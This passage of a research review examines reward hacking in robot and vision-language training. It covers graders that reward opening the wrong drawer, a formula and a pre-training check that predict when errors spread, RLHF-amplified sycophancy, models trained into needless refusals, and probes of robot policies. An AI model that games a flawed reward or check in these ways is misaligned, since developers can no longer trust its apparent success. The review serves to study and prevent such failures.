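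The researchers suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good trajectories to compare, so the reward learns fine distinctions among them but little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a policy starting from scratch needs. They did not find this trend in small grid worlds. In one, where the agent should stay in an inner room, a single reward network sometimes gave high scores to parts of the outer room it had rarely met in training. Averaging five networks reduced these mistaken scores, and every policy trained from scratch then did at least as well as the original.

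This matters when developers train a translator once and then reuse it. The translator may have guided one robot successfully because that robot never tried the behaviour the translator overrates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on rewards that its method had corrected with feedback. New policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic, glucose control and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task fell when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. A repaired reward can therefore still fail under more optimization than the repair used.

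Other researchers try to separate the cue from the cause inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a method that divides a language model's embedding into two parts and computes the reward from only one. An adversary tries to predict the preferences from the other part, and training alters the embedding until the adversary fails. The method made rewards less sensitive to flattery and the length of an answer. But the training removes everything that predicts the preferences from that other part, including spurious cues. If cue and cause always coincide in the data, the procedure can't identify which belongs in the reward. The reasons that Hwang and colleagues paired with each preference supply that information, as do recordings in which cue and cause occur separately.

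### Which failures are worth collecting

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four sources of such recordings in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, using one robot arm and five tasks, including pouring from a cup and stacking cups. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the arm through a mistake and the robot then repeats it on camera. Policy rollouts are attempts by an existing policy, and they cost about half as much to collect. Human videos show a person making the mistake by hand, so they need no robot, but a person's body differs from the robot's. Simulated failures come from a digital copy of the scene, where a program disturbs a successful attempt, for example by releasing the object early. They are the cheapest source once the scene is built, but they look different from real video.

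The researchers adapted Robometer separately to each source and used its rewards to train a real robot on three tasks. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions, with kinesthetic teaching highest. The best and worst sources differed by only eight successes over 60 trials per version, so the cheap sources worked well despite their different appearance or embodiment.

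The original Robometer hurt performance most in cup stacking, where training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. This happened even though the training signal also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer scored progress at about 50% before the robot had moved any cups. On a test recording of a failed pour, which a person had marked 0.4, its score rose to 0.77 because the cup moved as it would in a successful pour.

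More failures did not always help. Ten policy rollouts per task were about as useful as five kinesthetic examples, but 20 made the reward less accurate than no adaptation at all. Simulated failures improved the reward at up to ten per task and made it worse at 25 to 30. The model also trained for proportionally more steps on the larger sets, so either the extra data or the longer training could be responsible. Visual realism made no difference with five simulated trajectories per task, but with ten, only the realistic version still improved the reward. Putting the same kinds of examples in GPT-4o's prompt, without training the model on them, had almost no effect.

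Two features of the study limit what it shows about learning from failures. First, every adapted model also learned from successful demonstrations of the same tasks, and the robot experiments had no version adapted to successes alone. Some of the improvement over the original Robometer may therefore come from familiarity with the scene. Second, the program that generated the simulated failures produced missed grasps, collisions and badly aimed placements, but it never sent the arm to a different object. A grader could learn from those examples that motion alone is not progress without learning to check whether the arm went to the object named in the task.

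Rewards with better offline scores did not reliably produce more successful robots. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with the robot's success rate was 0.40 for ranking trajectories and 0.24 for detecting successes, and neither was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83, but they worked in simulation and compared training checkpoints of one model. The offline tests of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues did reveal the original Robometer's failure on cup stacking. They were little help in choosing among the remaining rewards, partly because the researchers had already picked the adapted versions for their high offline scores, which left too little variation to detect a correlation easily.

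## Whether translation errors reach the trained behaviour, and whether this can be predicted

Before spending days on training, a developer would like to know which of a translator's errors the policy will learn. Offline scores were little help to Thiruvenkadam and colleagues in predicting which of their rewards would produce the better robot.

Some failures are easy to notice by measuring true success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model graded a policy on a task called Assemble-Nut and often reported success before the task was complete. The policy collected more and more of this false reward and never completed the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a fall in true performance part of the definition of reward hacking. A developer who relies on that definition will be reassured by a rising success rate,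 but *CriticHack* describes a case in which that reassurance is false.

### The wrong drawer

The main experiment uses a simulated arm, a cabinet and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator assigns these labels, while the reward model receives only the instruction and eight pictures of the attempt.

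The policy is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise, over several steps, into a short series of arm movements. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer gave at the last picture. The researchers also trained other copies of the policy on RoboReward-8B's score, the reward recipe published with Robometer, or the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points.

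| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 points under true completion are within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in any completion run. Since the task, the initial policy and the algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

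Training on Robometer made the arm much better at opening drawers but no better at opening the right one. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before training and 52% after. Training on true completion raised that share to 66%. The researchers also repeated the experiment from a second initial policy and compared the same test scenes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

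Robometer's published recipe gives the error another way to reach the trained behaviour. It rewards progress and ends an attempt once the reported probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. In the real-robot training in *Robometer*, RoboReward gave high scores to attempts on the wrong object, which likewise ended them early and reinforced the mistake. Success there rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, so a reward model can clearly outperform its predecessor on one task and still share its fault on another.

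*CriticHack* then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with a matching cabinet and no further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of this gap is therefore uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion policies.

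### Why the usual checks pass

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which means that a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely above chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

A = λ · A_W + (1 − λ) · A_N

Here A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares successes with all other failures, and λ is the proportion of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so λ is 0.17. A_N was 0.914 because most other failures achieved little and scored low. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

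If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, A_W would have been 0, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Robometer came closer to this extreme over all the attempts by the second initial policy and its trained successors, where it usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes (A_W was 0.372) but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

To find out how much the score depended on the named drawer, the researchers rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions. The table gives the average probability of success that Robometer reported.

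| Instruction | Successes (middle drawer) | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

When the instruction asked for a cup, every score fell sharply, so Robometer uses the instruction to identify the kind of task. But asking for the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B failed the same test. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. These failures fit Robometer's near-chance result in RoboValue when the instruction named a different object.

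Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" to cancel the error made the ranking much worse, with an AUROC of 0.191, because the wrong instruction raised the scores of successes more than those of wrong-object failures. The test does not show whether the network lacks a representation of the named drawer or has one that does not affect the score.

### How training reweights a policy's attempts

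A short derivation explains why both outcomes grew. Training of this kind typically maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here τ is a trajectory, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's trajectories. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another can't raise the total. That requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be the same for every trajectory, which gives

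π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Adding up the trajectories that share an outcome c gives the new probability of that outcome:

p(c) = p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

Both averages run over the initial policy's attempts. When optimization is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β)

where r̄_c is the average reward for outcome c and r̄ is the average over all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. It does not have to outscore success.

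Suppose every attempt scores the average for its outcome, and 1/β is 1. Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall average of 0.32 then implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score) | Before × exp(score) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
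| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 1.408. If 1/β keeps growing in this simplified case, wrong-object failures keep rising to about 37% of attempts. By then the other failures are nearly gone, and the small advantage of successes begins to push their share back down. Scoring successes more generously would not prevent the initial rise. If every success scored 0.95, the average attempt would still score 0.37, well below the 0.61 for the wrong drawer.

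With the real individual scores and a β that matches the reward gained in training, the formula predicts that success will rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only redistribute behaviour that the initial policy already produces, so it can't account for new behaviour created by training. It was less accurate for a reward from a success classifier trained on simulator labels, predicting a 33.3-point gain in success when the actual gain was 15.9. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

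Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average scores. The researchers tested this with a policy restricted to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, training on Robometer reduced successes from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. A developer would notice this failure because successes fall so sharply. The same policy reached 54 successes when it trained on the true outcome. Across 26 such restricted settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

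The same mathematics applies to language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, under weak optimization, answers that agree with a user's false belief become more common if the reward model scores them higher, on average, than answers that correct the user.

### Predictions made before training

The formula needs only attempts by the initial policy, so the researchers could test it in advance. In a second simulated task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either nearly the same red or clearly blue. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it mostly stacked the other cube when the researchers swapped the two.

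In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, and most of those score low. In the stacking task, a policy that prefers one position gives up stacks from the other, so what matters is how the wrong cube's average score compares with the right cube's. Robometer tended to score stacks from the second position higher, and the near-red decoy looked too similar to the target to offset this. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the near-red decoy was in the second position and the target in the first. They predicted no increase if the two swapped places, or if training in the original arrangement also included the blue decoy.

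All three predictions held. In the flagged arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer also eliminated them, and success reached 88% and 84%.

The researchers turned the rule into a check for use before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
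2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The researchers applied it in nine studies. In the table, the comparison score is the average over all attempts for the drawer task and over successful attempts for the stacking task. A re-rendered reward is a repair that the researchers designed using the same rule.

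| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted rise | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
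| Stacking, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can foresee how a translator's error will affect a policy. But the nine cases are not independent, because they cover only two tasks in one research group's simulator, and four of the five drawer studies start from the same policy.

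The stacking predictions also depended on knowing how the policy chose a cube. With the near-red decoy in the first position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. A developer using the drawer version of the rule would therefore have predicted more wrong-object stacks, but they disappeared. In the arrangement with both decoys, a calculation that treated the two colours separately predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall when the decoy was near-red, but it rose by 52 points. The researchers had predicted this rise because the policy made the same choice of position for both colours. On a new task, a developer would have to swap the objects and watch the initial policy before choosing the comparison.

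The check also needs outcome labels, which a simulator can supply. On a real robot, a person can label 120 to 512 videos, fewer than the 5,040 attempts in one training run. The researchers tried the scoring step on videos of the physical arm before reward training. Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 across all attempts, so the check would have flagged the problem on the physical arm too.

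The check's most serious limit is that somebody must name the type of failure beforehand. Suppose Robometer also overrated attempts in which the gripper ends up blocking the camera's view of the drawer. Those attempts would count as "other failures", and the many low scores in that group could hide their high ones. The check also can't assess behaviour that the initial policy never produces. It can therefore test for a known type of failure, but finding unknown ones requires broader testing or inspection of the network.

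### Putting the other objects back

Gentler training only delays the problem, and fixing it requires changing the reward. When training started from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after ten rounds, even though the policy had hardly moved by then, and by 3.8 points after forty.

The re-rendered reward removes the credit a policy gets for moving something the instruction did not name. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state and, in the copy, returns the unnamed objects to their starting positions. It leaves the robot and the named object where they ended up, renders the eight pictures again and passes them to Robometer. If the policy wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new pictures show an arm beside a closed cabinet.

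Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement that the check had flagged, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no run produced a wrong-object stack. On the physical arm, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies.

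Two controls show that putting the objects back is what matters. When the researchers re-rendered the pictures without moving anything, three stacking runs still ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. When they withheld all reward if an unnamed drawer moved by more than a millimetre, successes in the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Nearly every successful attempt nudges another drawer slightly, so this rule also withheld reward from successful attempts.

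The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction refers to. A person or program has to link "middle drawer" to a particular drawer, which Robometer failed to do. The repair also would not catch an arm that puts the right cube in the wrong place, because the named object stays where the arm left it.

### Errors in rewards for models that answer questions about pictures

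Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how reward errors reach behaviour across more rewards, algorithms and model sizes. They trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. Most of their rewards were simple rules about the text of the answer, so the experiments are better evidence of the effects of training on a faulty score than of how a learned translator misreads words.

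The outcome-only reward gave 3 points for refusing a dangerous request and took away 3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for an answer and took away 1.5 for a refusal. About 36% of the training questions were dangerous, so a model that refused everything would average 0.36 × 3 − 0.64 × 1.5 = +0.12 points, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. Both figures leave out small adjustments for length and repetition. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart scores higher by always refusing. The reward also directly favoured refusing ambiguous questions.

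The answer-aware reward also gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. A third reward, with keyword evidence, added credit for mentioning things visible in the picture. It also added a penalty for words found in neither the picture's list of contents nor the reference answer. Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge the results. The table gives the reward hacking rate, which is the percentage of answers the judge classed as hacking, such as needless refusals or stock phrases.

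| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With keyword evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less. The same rule scored models of every size, so the improvement came from the policy, not a better reward. A more capable policy therefore does not always exploit a faulty reward more. But after the largest model trained on the outcome-only reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of its answers worse than those it had given before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, the figure was 26.4%, even though the average answer had improved.

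Ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the keyword reward. The rate also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, one exact sentence of apology earned 5 points and most other answers lost one point. Across model sizes, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with the GRPO algorithm and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the one with 8 billion parameters.

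Yao and colleagues also report a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among answers that the reward scored above the model's earlier answer to the same question. In several settings this rate exceeded the overall hacking rate, and they conclude that training creates failures. The higher rate does show that bad answers were overrepresented among those that gained reward. But it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also hacking, so it can't establish on its own that those failures were new. The comparisons with earlier answers are better evidence that training made the models worse.

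They also conclude that evidence from the picture helps only if something reliable checks it. Keyword evidence increased hacking at every size, because a model can mention a knife without using the picture to answer. When a vision-language model judged whether answers to chart questions matched the picture, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This drop is limited support for the conclusion, because the task changed along with the checker. The same model also checked answers during training and acted as the final judge, so some of the improvement may reflect learning what that judge accepts.

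Both this work and *CriticHack* find that a reward's errors reach the policy, and that an average improvement can hide harm. Yao and colleagues did not use the initial model's answers to predict which settings would go wrong. Their rewards would be a good test of the reweighting rule outside robotics.

### Choosing among finished attempts

Developers also use translators to choose among existing attempts, for example to discard bad demonstrations. An error often does less harm in this use because picking one of N independent attempts can make an outcome at most N times as common. If a policy produces some overrated behaviour once in a thousand attempts, picking the highest-scoring of 16 will return that behaviour at most 1.6% of the time.

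Training has no such limit. Suppose the overrated behaviour scores 1, everything else scores 0, and 1/β is 10. The reweighting rule multiplies the odds of that behaviour by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the behaviour then makes up 96% of attempts.

This explains why a grader can be useful for filtering data even if it is dangerous as a reward. Robometer and RoboReward both selected mostly complete executions in RRM-Bench-1K. *Robometer* used its model to retrieve relevant clips from unlabelled recordings. Policies fine-tuned on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies trained on the best competing selection.

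The protection is weak when the error concerns something the policy does often. Suppose that in the drawer task, the reward model scores successes and wrong-object failures above all other failures but can't tell the two apart. The best-scored of four attempts would then be a success 43% of the time and a wrong-object failure 35% of the time, compared with 17% and 14% for a single attempt. Selection would reproduce the pattern that training produced, without changing the policy. The real scores support this concern. Among 20,992 attempts in the study that began from the second initial policy, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer.

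Shapira and colleagues give the exact rule for selection. Let U be the fraction of the policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output, and let g be 1 if the output has the unwanted property and 0 otherwise. Picking the best of N changes the frequency of that property by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, the power gives less weight to every output below the very top, so the result depends more on what the highest-scoring outputs have in common. A test of this used questions in which a user states a false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction. Choosing among more answers increased agreement with the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

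A reward model's accuracy is also a better guide to how well it selects outputs than to how well it trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for picking the best of N outputs, but that a less accurate model can train a policy better. This is another reason not to choose a training reward by accuracy alone, despite the correlation Lee and colleagues found.

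When selection goes wrong, developers need to know whether no candidate was good or the selection rule missed one that was. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates these cases by recording the true outcome of every candidate that starts from the same state, then testing whether the rule recognizes the successful ones. If no candidate succeeded, a better translator won't help. If the rule missed successful ones, generating more candidates may make matters worse, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that this makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic form of selection to reduce this risk without retraining the reward model.

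Choosing among actions during an attempt protects less against translation errors than choosing among finished attempts. In *DiVeR* (2026), a robot samples several short sequences of actions at each decision, and a learned verifier chooses which to execute. Each choice affects the situation the robot faces next. The N-fold limit applies to each decision separately, so over dozens of decisions a verifier that consistently prefers the wrong drawer can influence behaviour almost as much as training can. Errors compound in the same way when a developer repeatedly filters a policy's attempts and trains on the accepted ones, because each round starts with more of whatever the translator overrated in the last.

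## Whether what a probe finds is what the system uses

Suppose an engineer audits the kitchen robot's translator with a linear probe, and the probe predicts the arm's distance from the pan almost perfectly from the trajectory embeddings. This shows that the embeddings contain the distance, but not that the translator has learned what "farther from the pan" refers to. The audit still has to establish whether the distance affects the score.

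In a joint embedding space, the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a trajectory's embedding is φ = (d, g), where d is the distance from the pan and g is how far the gripper has closed. A probe that reads the first number recovers the distance exactly. If the encoder has placed the sentence at (0, 1), the score is

ψ · φ = 0·d + 1·g = g

and the distance has no effect on it. In general, moving the embedding a small step ε along a probe's direction u changes the score by ε(ψ · u), so the engineer should calculate ψ · u before relying on the probe.

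In a video grader or a vision-language-action model (VLA), many layers may lie between the probed activations and the output, so a single dot product can't show whether the system uses what the probe finds.

### Safeguards for probes

Studies that used probes to find out what networks represent flourished between 2016 and 2019. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

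John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorize. The researcher gives each word a label, chosen once at random, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. Nothing in the network's training depends on these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. If those accuracies were 95% and 90%, the selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be weak evidence about the network.

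To test whether the network makes information easier to read, an engineer can train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network that never learned the task. If that probe does as well as the original, the information was already easy to read without the network under audit.

Neither safeguard shows that the network uses the information. To test that, the engineer has to change the activations, or block their route to the output, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance can alter a network's behaviour.

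### Robots that encode the request but don't follow it

Fang and colleagues found that VLAs often carry out a scene's usual task when asked to do a different one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked inside such policies to see whether the new request had been lost. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In the simulated LIBERO-Object tasks, a robot puts a grocery item in a basket. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another item that the robot could see and reach. They also ran the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

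The table gives percentages of trials. "Approached" means that the robot committed to an object, by moving towards it or trying to handle it.

| Setting and policy | Approached the named object | Completed the named task | Approached the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulated, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
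| Simulated, FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulated, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The policies did respond to language to some extent. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. Changing the instruction also altered the movements decoded from intermediate layers, although that analysis followed only one successful attempt per model.

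Jiang and colleagues paired each of ten simulated scenes and six real ones with six target objects, giving 60 simulated combinations and 36 real ones. They averaged the activations at the instruction's words and trained linear probes on the averages to identify the target or the scene. On held-out examples from both VLAs, the target probe's accuracy was essentially perfect and the scene probe's was close to perfect, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on these tasks.

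The target result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe could succeed by recognizing the item's name. Every instruction had the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", with only the name changing, and the probe read the activations at those same words. Jiang and colleagues did not use a control task. The standard one, which gives each name an arbitrary label, would have exposed the problem. With the ten items in the simulated set, it would be the same task with the labels renamed, so selectivity would be about zero. The result does show that the policy had not erased the name, but not that it had linked the name to an object in the picture. The scene probe is more informative. The words don't identify the scene, so information from the images must have reached those activations.

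Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributes to the action through attention, the mechanism by which one part of a transformer draws on another. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 2% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots) and 10% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 19% to 23%, about 12% and 14%. Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak, but it's hard to say how large a short instruction's share should be when the other inputs include whole camera images. In one example, they changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

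Finally, Jiang and colleagues split the instruction activations into 12 components and measured how much each varied with the target and with the scene. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the target at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. This fits the behaviour, but they state that none of these internal analyses establishes its cause.

### Cutting the routes from words to movement

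Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs went almost exclusively to where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

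The researchers then checked whether π0.5 could still find an object after it was moved. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Two related models, π0 and π0-FAST, showed no such increase. π0.5 seemed to locate the bottle, but its arm still mostly went to the old position.

In π0.5, an instruction can influence movement by two routes. On what Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, the instruction affects the image activations, which then affect the part of the network that generates actions. On the direct pathway, the instruction affects that part without going through the image activations. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn and measured the effect with a stricter count of reaches, which excluded reaches to places where another task's object had stood in training.

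| Route blocked | Reached the moved object, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 |
| Direct pathway | 64 |

The fall to zero suggests that grounding guides the arm, although damage to the network could also reduce success. The rise to 64 is harder to explain as damage, since damaging a network rarely improves its performance. The rise suggests that the direct pathway was steering the arm towards the object's old position and overriding the visual input.

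When the objects were in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct pathway blocked. An engineer who ran the intervention only on familiar scenes would have concluded that the pathway hardly mattered. Interventions therefore need test cases in which the suspected influences would lead to different actions.

The researchers turned the two cuts into a repair. π0.5 generates a movement in small steps, each with a velocity v that shows how to adjust the movement next. Let v_g be the change in v caused by the grounding pathway and v_d the change caused by the direct one. The repaired policy uses

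v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a strengthens grounding and b, which they set to 1, removes the direct effect. On the benchmark with moved objects, the repaired policy reached the target in 52.6% of attempts, compared with 22.0% before. It completed the task in 40.8%, compared with 16.6%, and needed no retraining.

The two papers report different results for one behaviour of π0.5. When the scene stayed the same and the instruction named another object, Jiang and colleagues found that the arm went to the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training. The papers used different combinations of scenes and instructions, which may explain the difference. A diagnosis made on one set of scenes might not hold for another, even in the same type of model.

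In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found the same gap between encoding and use in five VLAs. A linear probe on late layers distinguished types of prompt, such as correct, empty and negated, with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

They also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, it performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size made it perform the recorded task once in 48 attempts. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts.

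Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations store positions in the workspace, not a concept of the object. However, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action network, which are close to the output. Activations there may contain little except the movement itself, so replaying them would repeat the movement regardless of how the policy had chosen its target. A second experiment gives better evidence about that choice. When the models had no instruction, editing the vision-language part at the positions of the instruction's words restored the right goal in four of the five models, and random edits did not.

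### From policies to reward models

All three studies examined policies, so none shows that a separate reward model, such as Robometer, encodes the named object without using it. *CriticHack* found that Robometer barely distinguished the middle drawer from the upper one, but it measured only Robometer's scores.

The lesson transfers only if the grader learned from data in which it could usually assign the right mark without working out which object was named. This is plausible because graders learn mostly from mismatched instructions that name an entirely different task. But training on those instructions also penalizes a grader for ignoring language completely, which ordinary imitation of demonstrations doesn't do, so the gap may be smaller in graders than in policies.

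The grader must also still represent whether the named drawer matches the opened one. An engineer could test this by probing the grader on recordings in which the two vary independently. The probe should predict whether they match, because a probe for the drawer's name alone would repeat the weakness of the grocery experiment. It should also read the activations from which the grader computes the score. If the probe fails, the grader may never have compared the two drawers, in which case it needs different training data. If the probe succeeds but the score doesn't depend on the match, adjusting the last layers might be enough.

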